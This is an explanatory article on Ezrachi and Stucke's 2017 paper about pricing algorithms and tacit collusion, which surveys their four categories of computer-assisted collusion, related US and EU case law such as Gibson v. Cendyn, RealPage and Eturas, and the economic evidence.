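# Ezrachi and Stucke's "Artificial Intelligence and Collusion: When Computers Inhibit Competition" (2017)

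## The article and the law it starts from

*Artificial Intelligence & Collusion: When Computers Inhibit Competition* (2017), by Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, is a law review article about pricing algorithms, which are computer programs that set or recommend a seller's prices using data on costs, demand and rivals. Ezrachi is a professor of competition law at the University of Oxford and directs its Centre for Competition Law and Policy. Stucke is a law professor at the University of Tennessee. They ask what competition law (antitrust law, in American usage) can do about high prices once programs rather than people set them.

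The law against price-fixing requires an agreement. Courts now recognise one when executives meet and settle a price, but not when two programs track each other's prices and stop undercutting, even though customers may pay just as much. Ezrachi and Stucke sort computer-assisted collusion into four categories, ranging from programs that carry out a human conspiracy to programs that arrive at high prices on their own. They conclude that current law is unlikely to reach the latter.

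### Two versions

The news site PYMNTS published the abstract of Ezrachi and Stucke's *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* (2015) on 13 April 2015 and credited it to SSRN, an archive where academics post papers before publication. The Oxford centre issued the full text as a working paper. According to a University of Oxford notice, the paper won an Antitrust Writing Award in 2016 for the best academic article on concerted practices and was covered in *The New Yorker* and *Business Insider*. The *University of Illinois Law Review* published the final version in 2017, starting on page 1775, so lawyers cite it as 2017 U. Ill. L. Rev. 1775.

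The core legal argument is the same in both texts. The table summarizing it is also the same, except that the category Ezrachi and Stucke now call "Digital Eye" was called "Autonomous Machine" in 2015.

The framing changed more. In the working paper, Ezrachi and Stucke described their questions as "neither futuristic nor speculative". They cited the US Justice Department's 2015 case against David Topkins, a poster seller who had agreed prices with rivals on Amazon and used pricing algorithms to apply them, and they expected more such prosecutions. In the published article, they dropped both the phrase and the forecast, and warned instead that high prices without any agreement will become easier to sustain as more industries adopt pricing software. They gave no reason for the change, but it fits the evidence better. Topkins had conspired with people, so his case confirms that cartels (groups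 of rivals who have agreed not to compete) use software, but it has little bearing on whether software can keep prices high without a cartel. The published article also omits another confident line from the working paper, which expressed "no doubt that legality may be computed into any machine".

Most of the new material concerns remedies. The working paper had only two sentences on programming an algorithm to act as a maverick, a firm that disrupts coordination by cutting prices or expanding when its rivals do not. Ezrachi and Stucke give mavericks a full section in the 2017 text, where they also consider consumer-owned cooperatives that would return excess profits to customers. They add passages on making firms wait before they change a price, and on whether a government with enough data could set prices itself. They give a reason to doubt each idea, so they discuss remedies at greater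 length but with no more confidence. Their final recommendation is also vaguer. In 2015 they wanted checks and balances inside the pricing algorithm, together with a monitoring function, but they now suggest only that policymakers may need some checks and balances.

### Why price-fixing requires an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American statute of 1890, prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy that unreasonably restrains trade. All three require at least two parties, so a seller that sets its price alone does not violate the section, however high the price. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union reaches a little further. It covers agreements between firms, decisions by their trade associations, and "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly cooperate without quite reaching an agreement. A firm acting alone cannot violate Article 101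 either.

Express collusion is an agreement between rivals, open or secret, to fix prices or share out customers. American courts treat it as per se illegal, meaning they condemn it without proof of harm to the market. A defendant may argue that no agreement existed, according to the price-fixing guide of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law alongside the Justice Department. But once the other side has proved the agreement, the defendant cannot escape liability by showing that the prices were reasonable or that the plan failed. Individuals face up to ten years in prison.

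Most other agreements between firms come under the rule of reason, under which a court weighs a practice's harm to competition against its benefits. Courts usually apply it to agreements among competitors to exchange price data, since the exchange may help the firms plan sensibly as well as collude. European law makes a roughly similar distinction between agreements whose object is to restrict competition and agreements that merely have that effect.

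Conspirators seldom leave a signed contract, so courts will infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but matching prices alone are not enough. *Mini-Roundtable on Oligopoly* (1999), a note by the US Department of Justice and FTC for the OECD, lists the "plus factors" that a plaintiff typically has to add, such as evidence that the rivals talked, or conduct that would have been against a firm's own interest unless the others had promised to do the same.

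### Two petrol stations

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Petrol costs each of them $1.00 a litre, and competition has brought their price down to $1.03. Each is open ten hours a day and sells 1,000 litres an hour, for a profit of $30 an hour.

One morning the owner on the north side raises the price to $1.10, and the owner on the south side can see the sign. Staying at $1.03 would attract every driver on the road and earn $60 an hour, but only until the northern owner lowered the price again. Matching the $1.10 price would earn $100 an hour for as long as both kept it. If one owner then cut to $1.08, that station would win all the customers and earn $160 an hour until the other matched it, after which each would make $80. The owner who cut would end the day with $880 instead of $1,000 if the other matched within an hour, or $1,600 if the other took all day. So when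 each owner can see the other's sign and respond quickly, both know that neither has much reason to cut.

This is tacit collusion, or conscious parallelism: rivals keep prices high by watching and answering one another without any agreement. Drivers pay seven cents a litre more than they would under competition, or $1,400 a day between them. They would pay exactly the same if the owners had fixed the $1.10 over the telephone. The telephone call is a crime and the watching is lawful. (Usage varies. The US Department of Justice and FTC also apply "tacit collusion" to unspoken agreements, which a court can punish. Ezrachi and Stucke use it for parallel pricing with no agreement at all.)

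Officials receive the same complaint about real petrol stations often enough to have a standard reply. According to the Ohio Attorney General's *Frequently Asked Questions*, parallel price changes alone do not prove a violation, because petrol retailing is an "interdependent market". The FTC adds a more innocent explanation, that the wholesale price has gone up for everybody.

There is a case for leaving tacit collusion lawful even if it does harm. Posner (2015) gave the main arguments in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*, a federal appeals court ruling dated 9 April 2015, four days before the working paper's abstract appeared. Between 2005 and late 2008, the four big American mobile carriers all raised their price for a single text message to 20 cents, from prices that were commonly 5 cents and sometimes as low as 2, while their costs fell. An executive at one carrier called an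 increase "colusive" [sic] in an email. Customers sued and lost because nothing showed that the carriers had agreed to raise prices.

Judge Posner reasoned that the Sherman Act puts no duty on firms to compete. If following a rival's price were illegal, a seller in a market with few firms would not know what it could safely charge. It might have to prove that its price only just covered its costs, and courts would end up regulating such firms' prices as if they were public utilities. A newcomer that charged the going rate would also be breaking the law, which would discourage entry that might bring prices down. The US Department of Justice and FTC had similarly argued in 1999 that a ban would require firms to behave irrationally by ignoring one another, and that the only remedies would be price control or breaking companies up, both of them costly.

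Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor whom Posner names as an opponent, argued in a 2013 book that tacit collusion should count as a violation of the Sherman Act. Both sides agree that tacit collusion can lead to supra-competitive prices, meaning prices above the level that competition would produce, but they disagree largely about what a court could usefully order.

Ezrachi and Stucke accept the rule that one cannot condemn a firm for reacting rationally and independently to its market. They ask whether the law might treat the earlier step differently, when firms use "artificial" means to create a market in which tacit collusion works. The southern owner may follow the price across the road, but it is less obvious whether the same owner may install equipment that makes following immediate and certain, knowing that the other station is likely to install it too.

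### Merger control and section 5

Competition authorities already act against the conditions for tacit collusion when they review mergers. If a third station at the same spot always sells at $1.04, the other two cannot hold $1.10. If one of them offers to buy it, cartel law does not apply, because the high prices that would follow involve no agreement to fix them. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 does apply. It prohibits mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", and courts read "may" as permission to act on a probability before any harm has occurred. The US Department of Justice and FTC state explicitly that an authority can stop a merger because it would make lawful oligopoly pricing easier. Blocking the sale also avoids the practical objections to punishing tacit collusion, since nobody has to decide what petrol should cost.

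Ezrachi and Stucke compare the spread of pricing algorithms to such a merger because both can make coordination hold in a market where it used to fail. The comparison is fair as a claim about effects, but it offers enforcers little practical help. A merger is a single transaction between known parties that an authority can examine in advance, whereas firms buy or write software one at a time and usually report it to no one. Ezrachi and Stucke concede that, outside merger control, most agencies may lack the tools to respond.

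The possible exception in the United States is section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not require an agreement. On that basis, the FTC (1983) ruled against Ethyl and Du Pont, the leading makers of a lead additive for petrol. Each had independently adopted practices that made its prices easier for the other to predict, such as giving customers extra notice of increases. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 1984. Ezrachi and Stucke read that judgment as requiring the FTC to show either an agreement to use the practice or something "oppressive" about it, meaning an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of any legitimate business reason.

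Ezrachi and Stucke infer that firms could be liable for a pricing algorithm if they meant it to dampen competition, or if they were aware that this was the natural and probable result. The second ground goes further than the test they have just set out, which does not mention awareness. They also acknowledge elsewhere that a firm will nearly always have a legitimate reason for using a pricing algorithm. Section 5 therefore looks weaker against pricing programs than their table suggests, unless there are incriminating emails.

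The FTC has taken a broader view of its powers since the article came out. The FTC (2021) withdrew a 2015 policy statement that had limited its use of section 5, and in 2022 it claimed a much wider role in a replacement statement. Heather (2026), an official of the US Chamber of Commerce, thinks neither statement settled the matter. The Chamber is a business lobby that wants firmer limits. Policy statements do not bind courts, and it was a court that stopped the FTC in the Ethyl case.

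### The four categories

The two petrol stations can illustrate all of the article's categories. In Messenger, the owners agree on $1.10 and use their computers to apply that price and monitor for cheating. In Hub and Spoke, both hire the same pricing company, whose algorithm sets the price at each station. In Predictable Agent, each owner separately installs a program that reacts predictably to the other's prices, knowing that tacit collusion may follow. In Digital Eye, each owner gives a self-learning algorithm the goal of maximising profit. Each algorithm works out how to do this by trial and feedback, and the two arrive at $1.10 although nobody intended it.

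Ezrachi and Stucke's table lists the evidence of agreement, the role of intent, and the likely liability for each category. It includes Article 102, the EU rule against abuse of a dominant position, alongside section 5. They do not explain how Article 102 would apply to several firms that each price independently.

| Category | Evidence of agreement | Role of intent | Likely liability |
|---|---|---|---|
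| Messenger | Strong | Limited | Per se illegal |
| Hub and Spoke | Mixed | Helps to clarify purpose and likely effect | Per se illegal or rule of reason |
| Predictable Agent | None | Shows motive and awareness in facilitating tacit collusion | Possibly section 5 of the FTC Act or Article 102 |
| Digital Eye | None | No evidence of intent | Unclear |

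## Computers that serve a cartel, and rivals that share a pricing program

In the Messenger category, people agree to fix prices or share out customers, and use computers to apply the agreement, watch for cheating and punish it. Ezrachi and Stucke present this as the easy category, because the agreement is the offence and the program only helps carry it out. If the two petrol station owners agree on $1.10 and a bug makes their software keep charging $1.03, they have still broken the law. The software's behaviour is only evidence of how far the cartel reached and how much harm it caused.

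Prosecutors also have little to prove about state of mind. In a criminal case they must show that an agreement existed and that the defendant knowingly joined it. They need not show that the defendant expected prices to rise, and good motives are no defence.

The case against David Topkins, the Amazon poster seller, fits this description closely. He and the other sellers agreed on prices, then adopted pricing algorithms to coordinate price changes. The algorithms collected rivals' prices for the posters and applied the sellers' own pricing rules. Topkins pleaded guilty. Ezrachi and Stucke add a British case in *The Role of Secondary Algorithmic Tacit Collusion in Achieving Market Alignment* (2024). In 2016 the UK competition authority found that two firms, Trod and GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other's prices for posters and frames on Amazon's UK site and had used software to keep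 to the agreement. In both cases the sellers made the agreement before they used software to carry it out, and an investigator who found the agreement would have had little need to understand the code.

### Fares as messages

Airline Tariff Publishing, a case the Justice Department brought in 1992, is a less clear example. US airlines sent their fares to travel agents through a shared computer system. A fare could carry a first ticket date, before which nobody could buy it, and a last ticket date, after which it expired. According to the government, the airlines used these dates to bargain over fares. An airline that wanted a higher fare would file it with a future first ticket date, so it lost no passengers by proposing the increase. Rivals agreed by filing the same fare with the same date, and the exchange could run for weeks until all of them had done so. An airline could also propose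 withdrawing a discount by giving it a last ticket date.

The airlines also gave their fares footnote codes that travel agents could not see. They could use these codes to link a fare increase on one route to a change on another, or to threaten an airline that would not go along. Some airlines replied that customers benefited from advance notice, and produced statements from travel agents who agreed.

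The case ended in consent decrees (settlements that a court approves), so no court decided whether the signals amounted to an agreement. Ezrachi and Stucke put it under Messenger, yet they remark in a footnote that the exchange of information "greatly facilitated tacit collusion", which they define as lawful and distinct from Messenger. To give a clear example, they have to change the facts and imagine executives who first agree not to compete on certain routes and then program their computers to enforce the agreement. In the real case, the airlines communicated only through the fare system. A petrol station owner does much the same by putting up a sign reading "$1.10 from Monday" and taking it down if the station across the road doesn't change its sign.

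To discourage signalling, the decrees banned first ticket dates and allowed last ticket dates only in advertised promotions. Customers could then buy any posted fare the same day, so an airline that led a price rise risked losing passengers while it waited for the others to follow. Tacit coordination remained possible. One airline later paid a $3 million civil penalty for signalling a price rise in a way its decree prohibited.

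### One program, many sellers

In the Hub and Spoke scenario, competing sellers (the spokes) use the same pricing algorithm, often from one supplier (the hub), and their prices align. Each seller has an agreement with the supplier as a customer, but the sellers may have no agreement with one another.

Ezrachi and Stucke ask whether the supplier built the program to help its users collude. If so, they would treat the arrangement as a conspiracy and analyse it as they do Messenger. If not, a competition authority can still use the rule of reason to assess how the agreements with the supplier affect competition.

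The difference can depend on what the program maximises. Suppose two petrol stations each charge $1.10 and earn $100 an hour. A program that maximises only the southern station's profit over the next hour will recommend a cut to $1.08, because that station would then take all the customers and earn $160. A program that maximises the stations' combined profit will never recommend the cut, because it would reduce the total from $200 to $160. In their 2024 article, Ezrachi and Stucke describe alignment as becoming complete when the program makes this joint calculation.

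An investigator would have to read the code to find out which calculation it performs, and Ezrachi and Stucke admit that this makes the category hard to enforce. The program's design is good evidence of what the supplier wanted, but the station owners may never have seen the code, a further difficulty that Ezrachi and Stucke do not discuss. In *Interstate Circuit*, the 1939 Supreme Court case on which they rely, there was also evidence about the spokes. A cinema owner approached eight film distributors separately, told each that the others would receive the same proposal, and explained that the plan needed all of them. Each distributor that went along joined a conspiracy without having to speak to another. Without comparable evidence of what the users knew, collusive design seems to support a case against only the supplier.

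Ezrachi and Stucke would have courts consider intent by asking whether the firms meant to bring about a clearly illegal result, such as a price-fixing agreement, or knew that an illegal result was probable and it then occurred. Emails showing either could reveal that seemingly ordinary software contracts were in substance an agreement between rivals. They could also help a court predict the effects, and help officials choose between criminal and civil proceedings. The Justice Department's manual advises against criminal charges where the suspects clearly did not appreciate the consequences of their actions. A seller may expect shared software to raise prices, but higher prices are not an illegal result in themselves, so a court still has to identify an unlawful result that the seller knew about.

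Ezrachi and Stucke's main example is Uber, whose algorithm sets the fare for the drivers who use its app. They suggest that as more drivers and passengers join, the algorithm's price may come to substitute for a true market price, and that this leaves room for exploitation. They do not say how their test would come out. Uber drivers are about as closely aligned as they could be, and each can see that the others have accepted the same terms. But a passenger wants one quoted price from whichever driver is nearest, so Uber has an obvious reason for a single tariff besides restraining competition between drivers. The result also depends largely on whether Uber is supplying prices to thousands of small businesses or is itself a transport company pricing its own service. By 2024 Ezrachi and Stucke could report only limited antitrust scrutiny of ride-sharing prices.

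### When rivals buy separately

Suppose the two station owners buy the same software a few years apart. Each knows that the other has it, and each can ignore its recommendations. The Ninth Circuit considered almost exactly this situation in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the first American appeals court ruling on pricing software.

Hotel guests had sued Caesars, Wynn, Treasure Island and other operators on the Las Vegas Strip, along with Cendyn, which supplied their pricing software. The main program, GuestRev, used a hotel's own prices and occupancy and its rivals' public prices to recommend room rates at least once a day. A hotel could leave it on autopilot, and the guests alleged that Cendyn advertised a 90% acceptance rate for its recommendations. Staff needed special permissions to override a price, but hotels did not have to charge what GuestRev recommended. The hotels had adopted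 the software over about ten years, beginning with Caesars in 2004.

At first the guests claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use GuestRev and follow its prices. The trial judge found too few facts to support this, and the guests dropped the claim on appeal. They argued instead that the separate licences had together raised room rates, and that this was enough for a court to assess the licences under the rule of reason.

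The Ninth Circuit disagreed in August 2025. The court reasoned that a licence required the hotel to pay and Cendyn to supply software, but did not limit how the hotel competed for guests. It considered the hotels' separate decisions to buy GuestRev only parallel conduct, even if every hotel knew that its rivals had bought it. The judges compared Cendyn to a research firm that sells the same study of visitors' preferences to several hotels, each of which would still want to win customers from the others.

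The comparison is loose, because a study of visitors' tastes leaves each hotel to work out its own price, whereas GuestRev recommended the price itself, using a method that rival hotels also used. Whether that weakened competition is a question of fact, which no court would examine once the case was dismissed. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025) records one attempt to have a larger panel of judges rehear the case. The ruling stood, and the Supreme Court declined to review it on 20 April 2026, as Arcieri reported in *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). It remains binding in the Ninth Circuit's western states, but not elsewhere.

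*Gibson* is harder on plaintiffs than the test Ezrachi and Stucke propose, which would let an authority judge innocently designed software by its effects. Under *Gibson*, a court applies the rule of reason only if the agreement with the supplier itself restrains competition between the users. A rise in prices after the users sign up does not show such a restraint.

A few changes to the facts could still reverse the result. First, the court noted that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information with the others. GuestRev used a hotel's information only to price that hotel's rooms.

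A commitment to accept the recommended price would also matter, and its effect would depend on whether the hotels made it to one another or to Cendyn. If they promised one another to follow GuestRev, they would be fixing prices, even if their contracts with Cendyn left them free to deviate. The court cited a 1960 case in which car dealers' price list was illegal, although it bound nobody, because they had agreed to use it as their starting point. If each hotel independently gave Cendyn binding control over its prices, there would be no promise between rivals, and the court expressly left open whether that would be illegal. Uber's drivers are arguably in this position.

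The remaining possibility is that a supplier proposes collective action and rivals respond by signing up. The US agencies have argued that rivals can break the law this way without any direct agreement among themselves, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025). The argument applies *Interstate Circuit* to software. The Justice Department made it to the Ninth Circuit in *Gibson*, but the guests ultimately dropped the claim to which it was most relevant, and the judges did not rule on that claim.

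### RealPage

The litigation over RealPage, a Texas company that sells rent-setting software to landlords, centred on pooled data. Renters and students filed more than twenty lawsuits, which ended up before a federal court in Tennessee. In December 2023 that court let the renters' claims go ahead. As Ezrachi and Stucke recount, the judge's "most persuasive evidence" of an agreement between landlords was that each had given RealPage its private commercial data, knowing that RealPage required the same from competing landlords and would use all of it to recommend rents. A landlord would be unlikely to give such data to a service that helped its rivals undercut it.

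The Justice Department had urged the court to treat the arrangement as per se illegal. The court nonetheless chose the rule of reason, because this was not a traditional price-fixing conspiracy, and left itself free to reconsider after seeing more evidence. The students lost because their complaint did not adequately set out the harm to competition, which the per se rule would not have required.

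The Justice Department and several states brought their own case in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants the following January. They objected to the sharing of data and to how the software worked. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes a "hard floor" and a "soft ceiling", both calculated from competitors' figures. The program would not recommend a rent below the floor but could recommend one above the ceiling. RealPage also held meetings at which competing landlords discussed their pricing strategies.

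Under the settlement filed on 24 November 2025, RealPage may not use competing landlords' private data when it calculates a rent, with narrow exceptions. It may use such data to train its models only if the data is at least twelve months old and does not come from a lease still in force. If the software can exceed the ceiling by some percentage, it must be able to go below the floor by the same percentage, which each landlord chooses. RealPage may not pressure or pay landlords to accept its recommendations. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the Department of Justice may extend by up to eighteen months.

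A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's deal with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). It lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four. The landlords have been settling one at a time. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports that the court approved a $7 million settlement between LivCor and nine states in June. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes a proposed judgment against Willow Bridge, filed on 6 July.

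The government's case against RealPage ended in a settlement, without a ruling on whether the company's software was illegal. The terms fit *Gibson* fairly well, because RealPage must now calculate a landlord's rents from that landlord's own data and public information, roughly as GuestRev did for hotels. Neither the settlement nor *Gibson* prevents competing firms from taking their prices from the same program.

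### The state statutes

California and New York both enacted laws on shared pricing programs in October 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. It prohibits using or distributing such a method as part of a conspiracy, which was already illegal, and coercing anyone to adopt the price the method recommends. The coercion rule applies even without an agreement between rivals, so it addresses part of the question that *Gibson* left open. The statute also makes it easier to bring a case under California's antitrust law, which is probably more important in practice. A plaintiff must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. Two station owners who bought the same software separately, and remained free to ignore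 it, would still have a good defence.

New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, is stricter but applies only to residential rents. It targets software that collects rent figures or similar data from two or more landlords, processes the data with an algorithm, and recommends rents or lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such a recommendation can break the law without having dealt with any other landlord. RealPage challenged the statute in federal court in November 2025 on free speech grounds.

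### Eturas

The Court of Justice of the European Union faced a similar problem in *Eturas* (2016), but it could apply a law that covers concerted practices as well as agreements. Lithuanian travel agencies sold holidays through an online booking system called Eturas. Its administrator sent them a message about limiting online discounts, then changed the software to automatically reduce discounts above 3% to 3%. Ezrachi and Stucke report that many of the agencies then gave discounts of 3% or less.

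The court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice. The agency could rebut this presumption by publicly distancing itself from the practice, reporting it to the authorities, or offering other evidence, such as a record of consistently giving bigger discounts. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it.

The Lithuanian agencies' silence therefore counted against them, while in *Gibson* the hotels' knowledge that their rivals used the same software would have made no difference. Different facts explain part of this contrast. The Eturas message announced a common limit on discounts, which is a term of sale, and the software then enforced it. Cendyn's licences did not set room rates. An American court might well have condemned the Eturas scheme too, by treating the message as an invitation to join a common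 plan, as in *Interstate Circuit*.

### Several competing suppliers

All these cases involve one supplier, but landlords can also buy software from Yardi, RealPage's main competitor. In their 2024 article, Ezrachi and Stucke argue that competition between suppliers may not keep recommended prices down. The suppliers of pricing software could tacitly collude with each other, which would raise prices in the markets their customers serve. Ezrachi and Stucke call this danger "secondary algorithmic tacit collusion".

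Ezrachi and Stucke imagine four suppliers that each set prices for 25,000 petrol stations along the American east coast. The cities have so many independent stations that owners acting alone could not keep prices up. But four suppliers are few enough to follow one another's behaviour, and each can see the prices at every station. If one supplier's stations start discounting in Boston, the other three can undercut them there while charging more elsewhere. Suppliers also advertise that their software avoids price wars, which reassures station owners and tells competitors what to expect. Once all four suppliers have learned that discounting is unprofitable, the 100,000 stations behave like a market with four sellers.

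A weak point in the argument is that a supplier could attract customers by helping its stations take business from the others. Ezrachi and Stucke answer that the other suppliers would respond too quickly for this to be profitable. Their answer requires each supplier to detect the others' moves promptly, and they accept that a long enough delay, or a maverick with enough capacity, could break the pattern.

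Their evidence is suggestive at best. They cite a study of German petrol stations that found higher margins after competing stations adopted pricing software, but the study did not focus on which supplier each station used. They also cite a 2021 study by Marcel Wieting and Geza Sapi of about 2,800 products on Bol.com, a Dutch and Belgian marketplace where sellers used at least six pricing services. For products with three to five sellers, the price of the most prominent offer rose by about 4% when two of them used such services, and by less than 0.5% when only one did. With six to eight sellers and two users, the rise was 0.78%. With nine or more sellers, the price fell, although the theory is supposed to explain how software can raise prices even in crowded markets.

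If secondary collusion occurs, it will be hard to challenge under existing law. A plaintiff would have to show that the suppliers had agreed among themselves, and Ezrachi and Stucke concede that suppliers which only monitor and respond to each other's prices do not violate the Sherman Act or Article 101. Evidence that the suppliers had exchanged confidential data would help the plaintiff. The District of Columbia's attorney general has alleged that RealPage's software took in private data from Yardi's software.

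## Pricing programs that raise prices without an agreement

Two of the article's categories, Predictable Agent and Digital Eye, involve neither a cartel nor a shared supplier. Ezrachi and Stucke distinguish them by what the designers foresee.

In the Predictable Agent category, designers program their algorithms to follow rivals' price increases and respond to their price cuts. The designers foresee that this will probably lead to tacit collusion. Ezrachi and Stucke (2020) renamed this category "Tacit Collusion on Steroids" in *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*.

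In the Digital Eye category, the designers of a self-learning algorithm may see tacit collusion as one of many possible results, but they cannot predict whether it will happen, when, or for how long. Ezrachi and Stucke assume that the firm has barred the program from illegal acts such as fixing prices or sharing out markets. The program could comply with this ban and still arrive at the price a cartel would have chosen, because tacit collusion is lawful.

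Court cases offer little help in judging either category, so the evidence has to come from economics and computer science. In *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, Brambilla (2025) found no documented example of Digital Eye and no European authority that had punished one. She sees a precedent for Predictable Agent in *Eturas*, but the Lithuanian travel agencies in that case were sent a message about discounts, so they were hardly acting separately.

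### How a program could keep prices up

Ezrachi and Stucke start with a market in which a few firms sell nearly identical products but cannot see one another's prices well enough to coordinate. Pricing algorithms need data, so firms that adopt them post their prices digitally, where rivals can read them. This makes the market more transparent, meaning that sellers and buyers can see prices and other terms of sale more easily and quickly. A firm can then detect a rival's discount at once and match it before many customers switch sellers.

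Speed also makes it less risky to propose a price increase. Firms have traditionally announced increases weeks ahead and waited to see whether rivals would follow. An algorithm can raise a price, check within seconds whether rivals have followed, and withdraw the increase if they haven't.

The article adds that algorithms can set prices that discourage new firms from entering. This would protect an existing arrangement, but a price low enough to keep newcomers out also limits how much the incumbents can overcharge. Finally, a program doesn't get angry or fear prison. Its lack of anger might prevent some pointless price wars, but its lack of fear should matter less, since tacit collusion isn't a crime and a manager would have no reason to fear prison for it either.

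Transparency is the most important and most ambiguous part of the argument. Buyers can use visible prices to find the cheapest seller, and Ezrachi and Stucke acknowledge that the standard model of perfect competition assumes they will. Algorithms also do not always make prices more visible. Majumdar (2018) reported the economist Mike Walker's point that when a program charges each customer a personal price, rivals have no market price to observe, so collusion would be particularly hard to sustain.

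By 2020 Ezrachi and Stucke had narrowed the claim to a limited number of markets. They expected the problem where a few firms sell similar products, can see and punish a rival's discount, and face little threat from new entrants or powerful buyers.

### Thirty days of undercutting

Another invented example shows how quickly a rival must respond to make undercutting unprofitable. Two online sellers offer the same kettle, and each earns $100 a day at the high price. A seller who undercuts earns $180 a day until the other matches the cut, after which both earn $60 a day. Suppose each seller plans 30 days ahead and the price, once cut, stays down for the rest of that time.

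Over 30 days, a seller who keeps to the high price earns $3,000. A seller who undercuts it earns $180 a day until the cut is matched and $60 a day after that. Undercutting therefore earns $3,600 if matching takes 15 days, but only $1,920 if it takes one day. The break-even point is 10 days. In this example, a pricing algorithm that cuts the response time from 15 days to one removes the reason to discount, even though costs, customers and the number of sellers are the same.

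Undercutting always breaks even when the head start lasts a third of the period the sellers care about. A seller planning 90 days ahead would need a 30-day head start for undercutting to pay, while one that expects to close in three days would need only one day. Fast software therefore does less to deter a seller that badly needs cash now from undercutting.

The example shows how a high price holds, but not how the sellers reached it. Farrell, in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and Coordinated Effects*, makes this point about the standard theory of repeated competition, which assumes that firms already have a common understanding and covers only whether they will stick to it. If both kettle sellers start out making $60 a day, one has to raise its price first. If that seller loses all its customers while it waits for the other to follow, a ten-day wait costs $600 and a one-minute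 wait costs about four cents. Quick signalling makes the attempt almost free, but the other seller still has to follow the increase instead of taking the customers.

The second kettle seller matches the cut to avoid losing business, as any competitor would. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, distinguishes this from costly punishment, in which a firm cuts its price further than its immediate interest requires to deter future cuts by a rival. Ordinary matching deters less, and it also occurs in most fully competitive markets. An investigator who sees two programs matching each other's cuts therefore learns little about whether they are colluding.

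### Whether rivals can coordinate without talking

Several economists think the real obstacle is reaching the high price. Schwalbe's *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion* (2018) drew on laboratory experiments in which people played competing firms. Exchanging information was vital to collusion when there were more than two firms. Schwalbe concluded that algorithmic collusion was much harder than legal scholars had assumed and not yet particularly relevant. Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steve Tadelis, whom Ezrachi and Stucke quote, similarly argued that coordination problems "are hard to solve without communication, even in simple static games". If these economists are right, competition authorities can keep looking for communication, which existing law already covers.

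Ezrachi and Stucke count Thibault Schrepel among these critics, although his complaint was different. In *Here’s why algorithms are NOT (really) a thing* (2017), he objected that nobody had measured the harm to consumers, and that algorithms were only a new way to carry out old anticompetitive practices. He searched a legal database and found that the number of American antitrust cases mentioning algorithms had been stable since 2007. His criticism of the evidence was fair in 2017, but counting cases is a poor way to measure conduct that the law does not prohibit.

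In their 2020 reply, Ezrachi and Stucke rely heavily on case law. Courts in the United States and Europe accept that firms in a concentrated market can raise prices together without communicating. If firms could not do this, a court could treat matching high prices as proof that they had talked. Instead, courts ask for further evidence before finding an agreement. In 2013, for example, the EU's General Court overturned a finding that royalty-collecting societies had colluded to divide Europe by country, because the European Commission had not ruled out that each society had decided independently. Judge Posner thought in 1969 that firms were unlikely to keep prices above cost for long without some explicit communication, but he accepted in the text-messaging case that they could.

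This shows that the critics disagree with the courts, but it is weak evidence that the courts are right about markets. A judge may refuse to infer a secret conversation from matching prices only because the judge cannot tell whether one happened. Ezrachi and Stucke concede that firms may sometimes have talked and hidden it. Their better argument is that real firms watch their rivals for years and learn how they respond, while laboratory subjects deal with one another for a few hours.

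Ezrachi and Stucke also cite two studies of what happened when governments made fuel prices easier to see. In 2012 Chile required petrol stations to keep their current prices posted on a public website. Fernando Luco found that the stations' margins rose by 10% on average. Germany made stations report price changes in real time and passed the data on to consumers, hoping that drivers would find cheaper fuel. Ralf Dewenter and colleagues found that petrol prices rose by about 1.2 to 3.3 euro cents a litre compared with a control group, and diesel by about 2 cents.

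The German companies had been following one another closely before this. Station owners drove past their competitors several times a day to note prices. When Aral began a round of increases, Shell followed exactly three hours later in 90% of cases, and Aral did the same when Shell went first. Ezrachi and Stucke infer that the companies were colluding tacitly and that the new data made tacit collusion easier. But a secret cartel would also benefit from better data on its members' prices, so the increase doesn't rule out communication.

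In Chile, margins rose most in poorer areas where drivers compared prices little or not at all, and rose least, or even fell, where drivers searched a lot. Price transparency seems to help sellers or drivers depending on which group uses it more.

Both fuel studies test the effects of price transparency. They support one step of the argument, that sellers may gain more than buyers when prices become visible, but neither examines whether software made the difference. A study by David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos, which Ezrachi and Stucke cite more briefly, answers the communication objection more directly. It found that petrol retailers had systematically used their prices, rather than explicit communication, to coordinate, which at least suggests that firms can reach a high price without meeting.

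### Simulated sellers

Theorists had already suggested that algorithms might collude more readily than people. *Algorithmic-facilitated Coordination* (Gal, 2017) cites a model by Bruno Salcedo in which firms compete through algorithms that they can revise only occasionally. Collusion is inevitable in the model, but this result depends on assumptions such as demand changing more often than the algorithms do.

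An early experiment that Ezrachi and Stucke describe came closer to the Predictable Agent scenario. Nan Zhou and colleagues designed an algorithm to draw its opponent into collusion and had people play 600 rounds against it. In each round the person and the program chose how much to produce, and the person then learned only what profit each had made. The pair reached almost complete collusion after about 400 rounds, while two people playing each other took about 800. However, the market had only two sellers, and Schwalbe's objection concerns markets with more.

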